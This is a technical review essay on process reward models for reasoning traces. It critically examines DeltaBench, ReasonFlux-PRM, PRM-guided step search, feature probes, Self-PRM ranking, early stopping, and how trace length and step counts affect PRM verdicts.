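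Still, the word "wait" does not prove that a correction follows, and failed rechecks like those in Yang's example of the five runners also occur elsewhere. A PRM would accept many failed reflections if it gave every reflection a high score, but it would miss the real corrections in about a third of these traces if it ignored reflections altogether. To tell real corrections from failed ones, it has to check whether the new step identifies an actual error and whether the replacement result is right.

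DeltaBench also labels each section as useful or redundant, separately from whether it is correct. On average, annotators judged 27% of the sections in a trace redundant. A redundant section may still be correct, so a PRM that gives low scores to repetition and detours would reject sound reasoning even where there was no error to correct.

DeltaBench doesn't report PRM scores separately for corrected errors, but its labels would make this analysis possible. One could select the wrong sections that an effective reflection later addresses, then compare the PRM's scores for sound sections before the error and after the correction. Lower scores after the correction would indicate that the error still affects the scores, while a high score for the wrong section itself would indicate that the PRM had missed the error. The annotations mark where a reflection begins but not which error it concerns,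 so someone would first have to read the traces to match reflections to errors.

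## ReasonFlux-PRM: scoring the thinking against scoring the final response

DeltaBench tests PRMs only on long traces, so it can't show whether they would do better on tidy solutions to the same problems. Zou and colleagues ran a PRM on both a reasoning model's thinking and the concise final response that follows it. Both texts answer the same problem, so the problem's difficulty can't explain why a PRM judges one more accurately than the other.

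One example in the ReasonFlux-PRM paper asks for the percentage error in the energy stored by two capacitors connected in series. In its thinking, the model remarks that it first had the formula for parallel capacitors in mind. It then calculates an uncertainty of 4.33 picofarads, tries a second method, gets 6 picofarads and continues with that. The final response uses the 6 picofarads to reach 1.3% in six steps and doesn't mention the parallel formula or the 4.33.

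### Telling two models apart

In the first study, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored solutions to the same 1,000 problems from R1 and Gemini Flash Thinking. Zou and colleagues split the text into steps at blank lines and averaged the step scores. For the thinking traces, the two models' score distributions overlapped heavily, although R1 scored higher on average and had more traces above 0.6. For the final responses, the distributions separated more clearly. The researchers conclude that the PRM has trouble telling good thinking from bad.

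But the study measures whether the PRM can tell two models apart, which is only a proxy for judging quality, since both models write good and bad traces. The problems come from s1K, a dataset of 1,000 questions with reasoning traces. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that an automatic grader judged 53.6% of Gemini's solutions and 63.0% of R1's to be correct. At those rates, even a perfect judge of final answers, scoring 1 for right and 0 for wrong, would give the two models score distributions that overlap by 91%.

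Heavy overlap can therefore occur even when the scoring is accurate, and a clear separation could mean that the PRM responds to one model's style. *AIR* (2025), a paper on selecting training data, describes R1's traces for these questions as generally more extensive and better reasoned than Gemini's, so the comparison can't separate the effects of source, length and quality.

### Choosing traces for fine-tuning

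In the second study, the data-selection experiment mentioned earlier, four PRMs ranked the 59,000 Gemini traces by mean step score. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on each PRM's top 1,000 traces, on 1,000 random traces, and on s1K, which they describe as human-curated. The table shows the trained model's accuracy in percent. GPQA-Diamond is a set of 198 doctoral-level science questions.

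| Training traces chosen by | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH500 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 16.7 | 20.0 | 68.4 | 34.8 |
| Math-Shepherd PRM | 13.3 | 6.7 | 67.8 | 33.3 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 13.3 | 13.3 | 71.8 | 37.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 26.7 | 20.0 | 73.2 | 39.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, on thinking | 33.3 | 26.7 | 77.0 | 39.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, on responses | 36.7 | 26.7 | 77.8 | 40.9 |
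| People (s1K) | 33.3 | 33.3 | 78.8 | 41.4 |

One problem is worth 3.3 points on AIME 2024 and 6.7 points on AIME 2025, where the researchers used only 15 problems. Selecting by the response instead of the thinking therefore gained one AIME problem, four MATH500 problems and three science questions.

These gains are too small to be strong evidence. When Muennighoff and colleagues compared a larger model trained on s1K with one trained on all 59,000 traces, the AIME 2024 scores also differed by 3.3 points, with a 95% interval from −13.3 to +20.0. On MATH500, the interval extended about 2.5 points on either side of zero.

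The larger differences in the table are more informative. The model solved 43 more MATH500 problems with traces that Qwen's 72-billion-parameter PRM had chosen by their thinking than with random traces, so the Qwen PRM's scores for thinking must carry useful information. The Math-Shepherd PRM's choice was no better than random selection.

Losing to s1K isn't good evidence that a PRM misjudges steps either, because s1K's creators mainly selected questions. They removed any question that either of two Qwen models could solve, then sampled across subject areas with a preference for long traces. They took only 384 of the 1,000 examples directly from collections they considered high-quality, and they kept traces with wrong answers. Selecting for a high mean step score, however, probably favours easy questions, because few steps go wrong on them, so even a PRM that judged every step perfectly could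 choose worse training data than s1K.

Fine-tuning is an indirect test even when the question is the same. *LARK* (2026), which presents a trace-selection method, notes that traces that correctly answer the same question can still give the model in training very different signals. A cleaner experiment would use the same questions for every PRM, give each PRM several traces per question, and also check its step scores against human labels.

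### What else differs between thinking and response

Zou and colleagues give two explanations. The thinking differs from the final responses in structure and format, and existing PRMs had no scored thinking traces in their training data. *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides independent support for the structural explanation. It labelled the role of each step in 1,260 traces and found that between 24% and 51% of the steps that PRMs flagged as errors in reasoning models' traces were planning or reflection. These steps state what to do next or comment on earlier work, so many contain no inference that could be wrong. The next section covers experiments on a PRM's internal features that also bear on the role of formatting.

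However, the thinking also contains errors that the response leaves out. Lee, Agarwal and colleagues found that reasoning models don't use most of their wrong steps to derive the final answer, but a mean score still counts them. In the six-step trace about multiples of 3 and 5, sensible step scores average 0.71. A response that went straight to 33 + 20 − 6 = 47 might average 0.95 with the same PRM. So the PRM could be equally accurate on both texts, and the thinking could score lower only because the step scores are averaged.

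The number of steps also affects how far apart the mean scores of good and bad solutions are. Suppose that ten steps determine whether a solution is good, and that a PRM scores each of them 0.9 in a good solution and 0.5 in a bad one. If the response consists of just those steps, the means differ by 0.4. If the thinking adds 90 remarks and rechecks that each score 0.6 in both solutions, the difference shrinks to 0.04.

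Length may cause a more basic problem. Lee, Agarwal and colleagues note that Qwen2.5-Math-PRM accepts only 4,096 tokens. The average DeltaBench trace is longer than that, and the selection process for s1K favoured long traces. Many of the thinking traces in the first study were therefore probably too long for the PRM, while the responses were much more likely to fit. Zou and colleagues don't explain how they handled text beyond the limit.

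Editing the traces could separate these explanations. Deleting the corrected errors, as suggested earlier for Yang's paired test, would isolate their effect, and rewriting the thinking as a tidy solution that keeps the errors would isolate the effect of format. Comparing scores for the thinking and the response can't isolate either effect, because the two texts differ in both errors and format.

### The reward behind ReasonFlux-PRM

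Zou and colleagues' remedy is ReasonFlux-PRM, trained on both parts of a reasoning model's output. Each step of the thinking gets a target score built from three parts. Let s_t be step t of the thinking, a_t step t of the response, and Φ a pretrained encoder that turns text into a vector. The alignment and coherence parts are

alignment(t) = cos(Φ(s_t), Φ(a_t))

coherence(t) = log [ exp(cos(Φ(s_{t−1}), Φ(s_t)) / τ) / Σ_{s′} exp(cos(Φ(s_{t−1}), Φ(s′)) / τ) ]

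Here cos is cosine similarity, which is high when two texts have similar vectors. Alignment therefore rewards thinking that resembles the response. Coherence rewards a step for being more similar to the previous step than unrelated steps s′ from other traces are. The parameter τ controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the coherence score.

For the third part, quality, GPT-4o rates the soundness of the step, with the problem, the earlier thinking and the whole response in view. A weighted average combines the parts:

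r(t) = Σ_k w_k · k(t), with w_k = exp(k(t)) / Σ_j exp(j(t))

where k and j range over alignment, quality and coherence. The part with the highest value gets the largest weight.

The alignment formula requires the thinking and the response to have the same number of steps. They rarely do, and the paper doesn't explain how to pair the steps when the numbers differ.

A separate reward covers the whole trace. GPT-4o summarises the trace's strategy as a short template, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct tries to solve the problem five times by following it. The reward is the share of attempts that succeed. This resembles Monte Carlo labelling, except that the sampler receives the template instead of the unfinished trace.

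Training minimises the squared difference between the PRM's scores and both kinds of target. The appendix describes training on 1,000 examples from OpenThoughts-114K, a public collection of R1 traces, although the introduction mentions 10,000. ReasonFlux-PRM ranks traces by the mean step score plus α times the score for the whole trace.

### What happens to a corrected error

The parts of this reward treat a corrected error in conflicting ways. In the six-step trace, step 2 gives a false total and step 4 corrects it. The false total has high coherence because it continues the addition in step 1. It may also closely match a line in the response such as "33 + 20 − 6 = 47", because similarity reflects wording and topic more than whether a number is right. Only the quality rating directly targets the error.

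Step 4 interrupts a remark about half of the numbers qualifying, so its coherence may be low. Its alignment depends on whether the response mentions the overlap. The table shows how invented values would combine, assuming that all three parts lie between 0 and 1. (The coherence formula doesn't guarantee that range, so the developers presumably rescaled it.)

| Step | Alignment | Quality | Coherence | Target score |
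|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, the false total | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| 4, the correction | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.65 |

GPT-4o rates both steps sensibly, but the error gets a slightly higher target than its correction. The weighting raises both targets above their plain averages, which are 0.55 for the correction and 0.57 for the error. Under this weighting, a step with a quality of 0 can still have a target of 0.84 if the other two parts are 1.

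If a model abandons a whole approach, the final response follows the new one, so the abandoned steps get low alignment scores and the new steps get high ones. This helps when the old approach was wrong, but it also lowers the targets for sound exploration that the model didn't need. The first step of the new approach may still score lower on coherence because it changes direction abruptly.

The reward for the whole trace penalizes corrections least. GPT-4o's instructions say a template may include "correcting mistakes", so the template for the six-step trace could warn against double counting. The smaller model would then probably succeed, but on a hard problem it might fail even with a sound strategy, as weak samplers do in Monte Carlo labelling.

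In its published formula, ReasonFlux-PRM includes the final response in the input for scoring a thinking step, unlike ordinary PRMs. This could also help with corrected errors, because the PRM could learn that a total of 53 conflicts with a final answer of 47. However, its training targets contain no explicit rule for when an error ends, unlike the labels Yang and colleagues used for their retrained PRM.

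The published case studies don't show how the trained PRM scores a trace that corrects its own error, because neither solution contains a corrected error. Both solutions look for the greatest value of −a² + 1/b², with a between −6 and −2 and b between 3 and 5. In the wrong solution, the solver minimises −a² when it should maximise it. That step scores 0.297, and the two after it score 0.238 and 0.280. In the right solution, every scored thinking step gets at least 0.815, and three steps that recheck the work get more than 0.92. The PRM thus gives high scores to sound rechecking and keeps its scores low while an error persists.

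### Results

In the fine-tuning test, the model trained on traces chosen by ReasonFlux-PRM-7B scored 40.0% on AIME 2024, 33.3% on AIME 2025, 84.8% on MATH500 and 47.5% on GPQA-Diamond. It solved 30 more MATH500 problems and 12 more GPQA-Diamond questions than the model trained on s1K, a much larger gain than scoring responses produced.

The comparison may not be fair, because the PRMs may have selected from different pools of traces. According to one appendix, the researchers ranked traces from OpenThoughts-114K for this test, but other appendices describe the pool of 59,000 Gemini traces, and the other PRMs' scores are identical to those from the earlier Gemini experiment. If ReasonFlux-PRM selected from R1's traces and the other PRMs from Gemini's, much of the gain could come from R1's traces being better. ReasonFlux-PRM also separates the scores of R1's and Gemini's traces more clearly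 than Qwen's PRM does, but it may simply have learned to recognise R1's style from training on R1 traces.

Varying α suggests that the step scores aren't the main source of the improvement. With α at 1.0, the trained model solved five of the 15 AIME 2025 problems and 84.8% of MATH500. With α at 0.1, so that the step scores dominated, it solved one AIME 2025 problem and 81.2% of MATH500, still above s1K's 78.8%. No single α in this test reproduces the main results, since 1.0 gives 33.3% on AIME 2024 and 0.8 gives 83.6% on MATH500.

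The reinforcement learning results are more convincing because they don't depend on choosing traces from a pool. The researchers combined each PRM's score with a reward for a correct final answer and averaged accuracy over 16 runs.

| Model in training | Reward | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH500 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Final answer only | 12.9 | 11.1 | 73.6 | 32.7 |
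| | With Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 12.9 | 13.3 | 74.8 | 32.4 |
| | With ReasonFlux-PRM-7B | 16.3 | 17.1 | 77.2 | 34.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Final answer only | 50.2 | 38.3 | 89.6 | 47.1 |
| | With Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 51.2 | 40.8 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| | With ReasonFlux-PRM-7B | 54.6 | 44.2 | 94.8 | 51.6 |

ReasonFlux-PRM ranks first in every column, including the one for the distilled model, which writes long chains of thought. But its reward again includes the score for the whole trace, so the gains could come from judging strategy better, even if scoring around corrected errors hasn't improved.

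An independent test of its step scores was much less favourable. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had experts label 1,860 steps in solutions that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote for olympiad-level problems. They scored each model by balanced F1, the harmonic mean of the share of correct steps accepted and the share of wrong steps rejected. ReasonFlux-PRM-7B scored 22.4, compared with 42.4 for Qwen's 7-billion-parameter PRM and 35.5 for the 72-billion-parameter one.

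That score and the balanced accuracy of 53.1% together imply that ReasonFlux-PRM classified about 93% of one kind of step correctly and only 13% of the other. Pandit and colleagues observe that weak verifiers mark nearly every step as correct, so the 13% is almost certainly the share of wrong steps it rejected. The corresponding figure for Qwen's smaller PRM is about 28%.

The test uses exam-style solutions instead of thinking traces, and its labels count any step that follows from a mistake as wrong. A fixed cut-off may also be a poor fit for ReasonFlux-PRM, because its scores combine soundness with similarity and coherence. This mix could also explain the permissiveness, since a fluent, relevant step can get a high target score even when GPT-4o rates it as unsound.

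## Using a process reward model to steer or rank reasoning models

Most of the experiments so far let a reasoning model finish its trace before a PRM scored it. A PRM can also choose each step as the model writes, so its scores shape the rest of the trace. Dontsov, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) tried this with seven language models in *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck*. The PRM's guidance helped all four ordinary mathematical models but mostly hurt the three reasoning models.

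### Five candidates for every step

Dontsov and colleagues used the simplest form of step-by-step search. The language model writes five candidates for each step, each ending at a blank line, and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B picks one to add to the trace. The search never returns to a dropped candidate. The table shows accuracy for a single unguided attempt, then accuracy with guidance. MinervaMath consists of university-level science and mathematics questions.

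| Model | OlympiadBench | MATH500 | MinervaMath |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Reasoning models* | | | |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.24 → 0.415 | 0.54 → 0.494 | 0.15 → 0.140 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.51 → 0.484 | 0.74 → 0.728 | 0.34 → 0.298 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.47 → 0.461 | 0.72 → 0.700 | 0.15 → 0.143 |
| *Ordinary models* | | | |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.30 → 0.364 | 0.66 → 0.688 | 0.24 → 0.251 |
| Mathstral-7B | 0.17 → 0.246 | 0.40 → 0.546 | 0.11 → 0.162 |
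| NuminaMath-7B | 0.19 → 0.216 | 0.43 → 0.522 | 0.10 → 0.147 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 0.11 → 0.188 | 0.36 → 0.480 | 0.11 → 0.195 |

Accuracy rose in all 12 comparisons for the ordinary models and fell in eight of the nine for the reasoning models. DeepSeekMath was also trained with reinforcement learning but doesn't write long chains of thought, and its accuracy rose a lot. Dontsov and colleagues therefore suspect that the drop comes from long chains of thought rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

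The ninth comparison contradicts the paper's summary that guidance consistently fails to improve reasoning models. R1-Distill-Llama-8B rose from 24% to 41.5% on OlympiadBench, one of the largest gains in the table. When the same model wrote four unguided solutions per problem, at least one was right for only 32% of problems. No other guided result exceeds the corresponding four-attempt figure. The entry could be a misprint, but the paper doesn't discuss it. The average change across the nine comparisons is almost exactly zero, but if this entry is excluded, the reasoning models lost about two points on average.

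Some of the losses are also small. On MATH500, Qwen3 solved six fewer problems and GPT-OSS ten fewer, but chance moves a score of 0.72 on 500 problems by about two points, or ten problems, in either direction. Qwen3 had almost no room to improve, since even four attempts raised its accuracy only from 0.74 to 0.75. R1-Distill-Llama had more room, with an accuracy of 0.65 for four attempts, but still solved 23 fewer problems.

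The unguided scores look low as well. R1-Distill-Llama solved 54% of MATH500, whereas a similar model distilled from R1 scored about 90% in Zou and colleagues' reinforcement learning experiments. A limit on output length could explain this, because it would cut off some traces before they reached an answer. Dontsov and colleagues don't report a limit. If there was one, the PRM could have changed accuracy just by giving higher scores to steps that made traces longer or shorter, which might explain both the losses and the occasional gain.

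It would help to have a control that picks one of the five candidates at random, which should give the same accuracy as an unguided attempt. If accuracy were lower, stopping and restarting the model at every blank line would be part of the problem, whatever the PRM's scores. The paper doesn't include this control, or a comparison with Best-of-5, which would use a similar amount of computation.

### Predicting the score from early layers

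Dontsov and colleagues suspected that the PRM was responding to the style of reasoning traces, so they examined its activations. Qwen's PRM has 28 layers, and each computes a new list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Activations in the first layers mostly carry information about individual tokens and their neighbours. Later layers combine information from across the text, and the PRM computes its score from the last layer's activations.

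A linear probe is a weighted sum of one layer's activations, fitted to predict some quantity, which here is the PRM's own score. The researchers took 12,000 steps from each language model, fitted a probe for every layer on five sixths of them and tested it on the rest. They measured success by

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

where y is the PRM's score for a step, ŷ the probe's prediction and ȳ the average score. R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a probe that does no better than always predicting the average.

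For ordinary models, R² was near 0 in the early layers and peaked only in the second half of the network. For reasoning models, it was already above 0.6 at the second layer. Dontsov and colleagues infer that the PRM judges reasoning traces by shallow pattern matching.

The result does not fully support that inference, because reasoning traces may vary more in ways that are easy to detect. Suppose half of a model's steps belong to its thinking and half to its final response. If the PRM's scores average 0.3 in the thinking and 0.9 in the response, with a standard deviation of 0.2 within each, a probe that detected only which part a step came from would reach an R² of 0.69. But the five candidates for one step nearly always belong to the same part, so this difference would hardly affect which of them the PRM chose. Measuring R² among candidates for the same step would be a better test.

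R² also kept rising through the later layers for reasoning traces, so early activations don't account for the whole score. A probe can only show that a layer contains information that predicts the score, not that the PRM uses it.

### Fifty features that prefer reasoning traces

To find out what the PRM might be responding to, the researchers trained sparse autoencoders on its activations. A sparse autoencoder's encoder converts a token's activations x into 32,768 numbers called features, and its decoder uses these features to approximate x as x̂. Training minimises the reconstruction error ‖x − x̂‖² while allowing only about 60 features per token to be nonzero. Because so few can be active, a feature often responds to one recognisable property of the text, and researchers interpret it by reading the passages where it is most active.

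Dontsov and colleagues trained the autoencoders on 800 million tokens written by R1 and an ordinary Qwen model. They then looked for features in layer 15 that were more active on reasoning traces. If a_R is a feature's average activation per token on reasoning traces and a_N its average on ordinary solutions, its preference score is

a_R / (a_R + a_N)

The researchers set the threshold at 0.7, so a feature had to be at least 2.3 times as active on reasoning traces. Fifty features met this threshold across different combinations of models and problem sets, and they confirmed the pattern on held-out combinations. Ten features responded to mathematical content or the way people discuss it, such as equations or words like "remainder" and "slope". The other forty responded to whitespace, special characters, punctuation and similar formatting.

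The researchers conclude that the PRM detects style instead of evaluating mathematics. However, they selected features that distinguish two kinds of text with different formatting, so we should expect many of them to respond to formatting. They don't report what share of the PRM's other features do, so it isn't clear that 80% is unusual. The features may also come from the language model that Qwen's developers turned into a PRM, since a language model must track punctuation and line breaks to predict text.

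Most importantly, a feature can mark a style without influencing the score. A direct test would set the 40 features to zero, have the PRM rescore the same candidates and check whether its choices change. If guidance then began to help reasoning models, formatting would be a convincing explanation for why it hadn't helped before. Dontsov and colleagues didn't run this test. The autoencoder for layer 15 also captured only 73% of the variation in the activations, so features it missed could matter too.

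The formatting category may include useful signals of self-correction. One of the paper's examples is capitalisation in "metacognitive discourse", meaning text in which the model comments on its own reasoning. A feature that responds to a capitalised "Wait" would fit that description. Although superficial, it would help a PRM locate possible corrections.

Neither analysis uses labels marking which steps are correct, so neither can show how the PRM scores an error or its correction. The researchers acknowledge that they studied a single PRM, lacked access to its training data and had to interpret the features subjectively. Their account agrees with Zou and colleagues' view that thinking traces differ in format from the solutions PRMs were trained on. The next section covers tests that change style directly.

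### Choosing before the correction exists

Choosing one step at a time would be difficult around corrected errors even if the PRM classified steps well. Suppose that the false total of 53 is already in the six-step trace, and that the candidates for the next step include these three:

- "So just over half of the numbers qualify."
- "The answer is 53."
- "Wait, let me check whether I counted anything twice."

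A PRM that scores whether everything so far is correct should give all three candidates a low score, because the false total precedes each of them. Those scores would be accurate by that definition, but the choice of candidate would depend on small differences between low scores. A PRM that scores each step separately should score the check highest, because it is the only candidate that doesn't build on the error.

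A process reward model (PRM) that judges each step separately can steer a reasoning model away from the better approach. Suppose one candidate step is a true statement in an approach that leads nowhere, and another contains an error in a good approach that the model would have corrected two steps later. The PRM would choose the true statement, and the better approach would be lost. When the PRM compares the candidates, the model hasn't yet written the dead end or the correction.

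Taking the best of five candidates also magnifies small preferences. Suppose each candidate has a 20% chance of being a recheck, so an unguided model would recheck at 20% of its steps. If the PRM scores rechecks even slightly lower than all other steps, the guided model rechecks only when all five candidates are rechecks, which happens 0.03% of the time. If the PRM scores them slightly higher, the model rechecks at 67% of its steps and may never finish. Real scores for rechecks and other steps would overlap, so the effect would be weaker. Counting rechecks in guided and unguided traces would show how strong it is, but Dontsov and colleagues don't report such a count.

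Agrawal and colleagues claim that wrongly rejecting steps mainly slows a search down, but this holds less well when the search permanently drops every candidate it doesn't choose. If only one of five candidates identifies an earlier error, rejecting that candidate can do as much damage as accepting the error did.

The number of decisions also affects whether a search succeeds. *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (2026) models a search as succeeding only if every choice leaves the trace in a state from which it can still reach the right answer. The chance of success is then the product of the chances at each step. If each choice is safe 99% of the time, a seven-step solution has a 93% chance of success, but a trace of 157 steps, the DeltaBench average, has a 21% chance. For reasoning models, this calculation is too pessimistic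 if it treats every false step as fatal, because a model that corrects itself can recover from many of them, unless the PRM filters out the corrections.

PRM scores are also less informative early in a solution. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (2025) reports a correlation of about 0.5 between PRM scores and final correctness near the end of a solution, and about 0.37 ten steps earlier. PRM-guided searches did no better than Best-of-N despite using more compute. The search method with the best average rank used only the scores of finished solutions.

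Guidance can still help reasoning models if the scorer is trained on suitable data. In *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wang et al. (2025) trained a value model and used it to choose between whole blocks of text. Combined with a weighted majority vote at the end, the search made better use of additional computation than plain majority voting or Best-of-N. They trained the value model on 2.5 million traces from DeepSeek models, labelling every token by whether the trace's final answer was right. Such labels don't penalise an error that the reasoning model later corrects, and a long enough block can contain both the error and the correction.

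This result shows that guidance can help some reasoning models. It doesn't show what Dontsov's PRM lacked, because Wang's scorer differs from it in training traces, labels and the length of text compared. Gan and colleagues compare labels more directly. In their beam search with Qwen3-1.7B generating the text, a model trained only on final outcomes remained competitive, while a PRM trained on automatically generated step labels did much worse. When a scorer is used to choose what to write next, it may be better for it to predict the chance of success than the correctness of the step.

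### Ranking finished outputs from R1 and QwQ

A PRM that ranks finished outputs avoids the problem of missing corrections, since the whole trace already exists. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Is PRM Necessary?*, had QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 write up to 64 solutions per problem, and had Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B choose one. The problems came from AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and CNMO 2024, a Chinese olympiad. These are the results for 64 solutions, in percent, with a single attempt for comparison:

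| Model and benchmark | One attempt | Majority vote | PRM | Self-PRM | At least one right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ, AIME 2024 | 73.3 | 86.7 | 86.7 | 90.0 | 93.3 |
| QwQ, AIME 2025 | 66.7 | 76.7 | 76.7 | 80.0 | 93.3 |
| QwQ, CNMO 2024 | 77.8 | 83.3 | 83.3 | 83.3 | 94.4 |
| R1, AIME 2024 | 80.0 | 86.7 | 86.7 | 86.7 | 93.3 |
| R1, AIME 2025 | 63.3 | 76.7 | 76.7 | 83.3 | 93.3 |
| R1, CNMO 2024 | 77.8 | 83.3 | 83.3 | 83.3 | 88.9 |

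The PRM tied with majority voting in every row. Feng and colleagues also tested 8, 16 and 32 solutions, bringing the total to 24 comparisons. The PRM tied in 17, did worse in five and did better in two, so their statement that PRMs often do worse than majority voting is too strong. Nearly every difference is a single problem, and one of the five losses depends on a CNMO score of 76.7%, which is probably a misprint because the other scores imply a set of 18 problems.

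Using the PRM solved one to four more problems in each row than a single attempt did, but a majority vote achieves the same without a PRM. On AIME 2025, both methods missed five problems for which at least one of the 64 solutions was right.

Feng and colleagues ranked each solution by its lowest step score, which penalises corrected errors even when the step scores are sensible. They don't compare this rule with using the last step's score or the mean score. They also don't say whether the PRM scored the thinking or only the final response, which usually omits the corrected errors. The experiment therefore can't show whether the step scores or the method of combining them limited the PRM's performance.

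In their alternative, Self-PRM, the reasoning model scores its own solutions. Self-PRM did better than majority voting in 13 of the 24 comparisons and never did worse, although most gains were again a single problem. This fits the results on ProcessBench, where R1 and QwQ averaged F1 scores of 83.5 and 83.7 at finding the first error, compared with 78.3 for the 72-billion-parameter PRM. Unlike an ordinary PRM, a reasoning model prompted to judge a solution can consider a later correction when it judges an earlier step.

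Feng and colleagues attribute the gains to a match between a model's reasoning and its own judgments. They didn't have R1 rank QwQ's solutions or QwQ rank R1's, so any strong judge might do equally well. In DeltaBench, R1 was worse at finding errors in its own traces than in other models' traces.

Self-PRM was also unreliable on hard problems. On one CNMO problem, three of QwQ's 64 solutions (4.7%) were correct. QwQ accepted 55 of the 64, of which two (3.6%) were correct. On the same problem, 19 of R1's 64 solutions (29.7%) were correct, and R1 accepted 39, of which ten (25.6%) were correct. Both models would have done slightly better by accepting solutions at random. Feng and colleagues take the higher share of correct solutions among those R1 accepted as a sign that R1 evaluates itself more reliably, but R1 also had more correct solutions to accept.

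The result is a little better across the 14 hard problems listed for R1, where about 18% of the solutions it accepted were correct, compared with 12% of all its solutions. Reasoning models may judge less accurately on problems they can't solve, which is where ranking matters most. On ProcessBench, QwQ judged 83% of solutions correctly when it could solve the problem and 72% when it couldn't.

### Stopping at the peak

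Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Is Not a Race*, also found that PRM-guided beam search doesn't consistently beat methods without a PRM on long chains of thought. They attribute this more to the traces than to the PRM. In their experiments, the expected quality of a step either rises and then falls, or falls from the start, so a search that keeps extending its traces adds worse and worse steps.

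Their remedy, Z-Score Guided Early Stopping, ends the search when the PRM's rewards indicate that quality has peaked. A z-score is how many standard deviations a value is above or below an average. If recent rewards average 0.80 with a standard deviation of 0.03, a reward of 0.71 has a z-score of −3. Because the method compares each reward with nearby ones, it should still work if a PRM scores one model's style consistently lower. Zhang, Gao and colleagues report that it outperformed both ordinary PRM-guided beam search and methods without a PRM across several benchmarks and model sizes.

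Early stopping could be risky for traces with corrected errors. In the six-step example, sensible scores drop from 0.95 to 0.20 at the false total and return to 0.90 at the correction. A rule that stops at the first sharp drop would end the trace just before the model fixes its mistake. Averaging over many traces can hide such recoveries because they occur at different points. If the PRM also measures quality, the quality curve could fall because the PRM marks down sound steps after an error.

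Stopping early may help for reasons unrelated to the PRM. *ESTAR* (2026) reports that in 71% of traces, the answer the model would give halfway through already matches its final answer. For these traces, the second half uses computation without changing the final answer. The other 29% include any trace in which the model corrects a wrong answer after the halfway point. Stopping traces at the same lengths without consulting the PRM would show how much its rewards contribute to the improvement.

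### Telling the explanations apart

Each explanation leads to a different prediction. If formatting is the main problem, rewriting candidate steps in the style of a textbook solution should improve the PRM's choices, even if the errors and corrections stay the same. If the problem is that the PRM chooses before a correction appears, the same PRM should do better with longer blocks, which give the reasoning model room to correct a mistake. If step quality peaks and then declines, guidance should help most early in a trace and little after the peak.

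The results count against a purely stylistic explanation. A PRM that responded only to formatting should rank R1's solutions no better than chance, yet Qwen's larger PRM selected right answers more often than a single attempt produced them. Ranking finished outputs also seems to do less harm than steering, as expected if missing corrections are part of the problem. But the two studies used PRMs of different sizes and different reasoning models, so this comparison is only suggestive. It would be more informative to run both procedures with the same PRM and reasoning model, especially on traces that already contain a known error, and count how often the PRM selects the candidate that fixes it.

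## How the number of steps affects the verdict

Reasoning models write much longer traces than the solutions most PRMs learned from, so length is a plausible cause when a PRM misjudges them. A longer trace has more tokens, possibly more than the PRM can process. It also has more steps, so the aggregation rule combines more scores, and it can put more text between an error and its correction. These problems need different fixes, but most experiments don't separate them.

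### Text beyond the window

A model's context window is the most text it can process at once. *ReasoningFlow* lists the window of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM as 4,096 tokens. Yang and colleagues tested this PRM on traces from their own fine-tuned model, and only the traces for grade-school problems averaged under 4,096 tokens. The last column shows how much of an average trace fits in the window, ignoring the question.

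| Problems | Average tokens per trace | Share that fits in 4,096 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 2,339 | all |
| MATH500 | 5,376 | 76% |
| OlympiadBench | 8,150 | 50% |
| AIME 2024 | 12,908 | 32% |

Yang and colleagues trained their own PRM on sequences of up to 10,240 tokens, which is less than the average AIME trace. They don't give the context windows of the Skywork and MathShepherd PRMs or explain how they handled text beyond a PRM's limit.

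If the software cuts a trace off at the limit, the PRM never scores the end of it. An error at token 3,000 stays in the input but its correction at token 5,000 drops out, so the error looks uncorrected. The "last step", whose score Yang and colleagues use in Best-of-N, would then come from the middle of the trace. If the software passes on the whole trace instead, the PRM has to score text at positions that didn't occur in its training, and those scores may be unreliable. In both cases, a longer window might solve the problem without new labels.

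### False alarms add up

Suppose a PRM wrongly flags 2% of sound steps, wherever they occur, and that these false alarms are independent. A flawless trace of T steps then passes without a flag with probability 0.98^T. The table also shows how low the false-alarm rate must be for 90% of flawless traces to pass.

| Steps | Chance of passing at a 2% false-alarm rate | Rate needed for 90% to pass |
|---|---|---|
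| 7 (average for GSM8K in Yang's tests) | 0.87 | 1.5% |
| 26 (average for AIME) | 0.59 | 0.4% |
| 100 | 0.13 | 0.1% |
| 157 (average in DeltaBench) | 0.04 | 0.07% |

This PRM judges step 100 as accurately as step 1, so the decline can occur without any weakness with long text. It can also occur without more text, if the same trace is divided into more pieces. The average DeltaBench trace has 157 steps but only 16 sections. If the PRM scored sections instead of steps at the same 2% rate, the trace would pass 72% of the time.

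Requiring every step to pass is the same as setting a cut-off on the minimum score. The product of the scores also falls with each added step, even without false alarms, while the mean and the last step's score do not necessarily fall. Short wrong solutions can therefore score higher than long correct ones under the minimum or the product. For example, a seven-step solution whose only error goes unnoticed passes 89% of the time, while a flawless 26-step solution passes 59% of the time.

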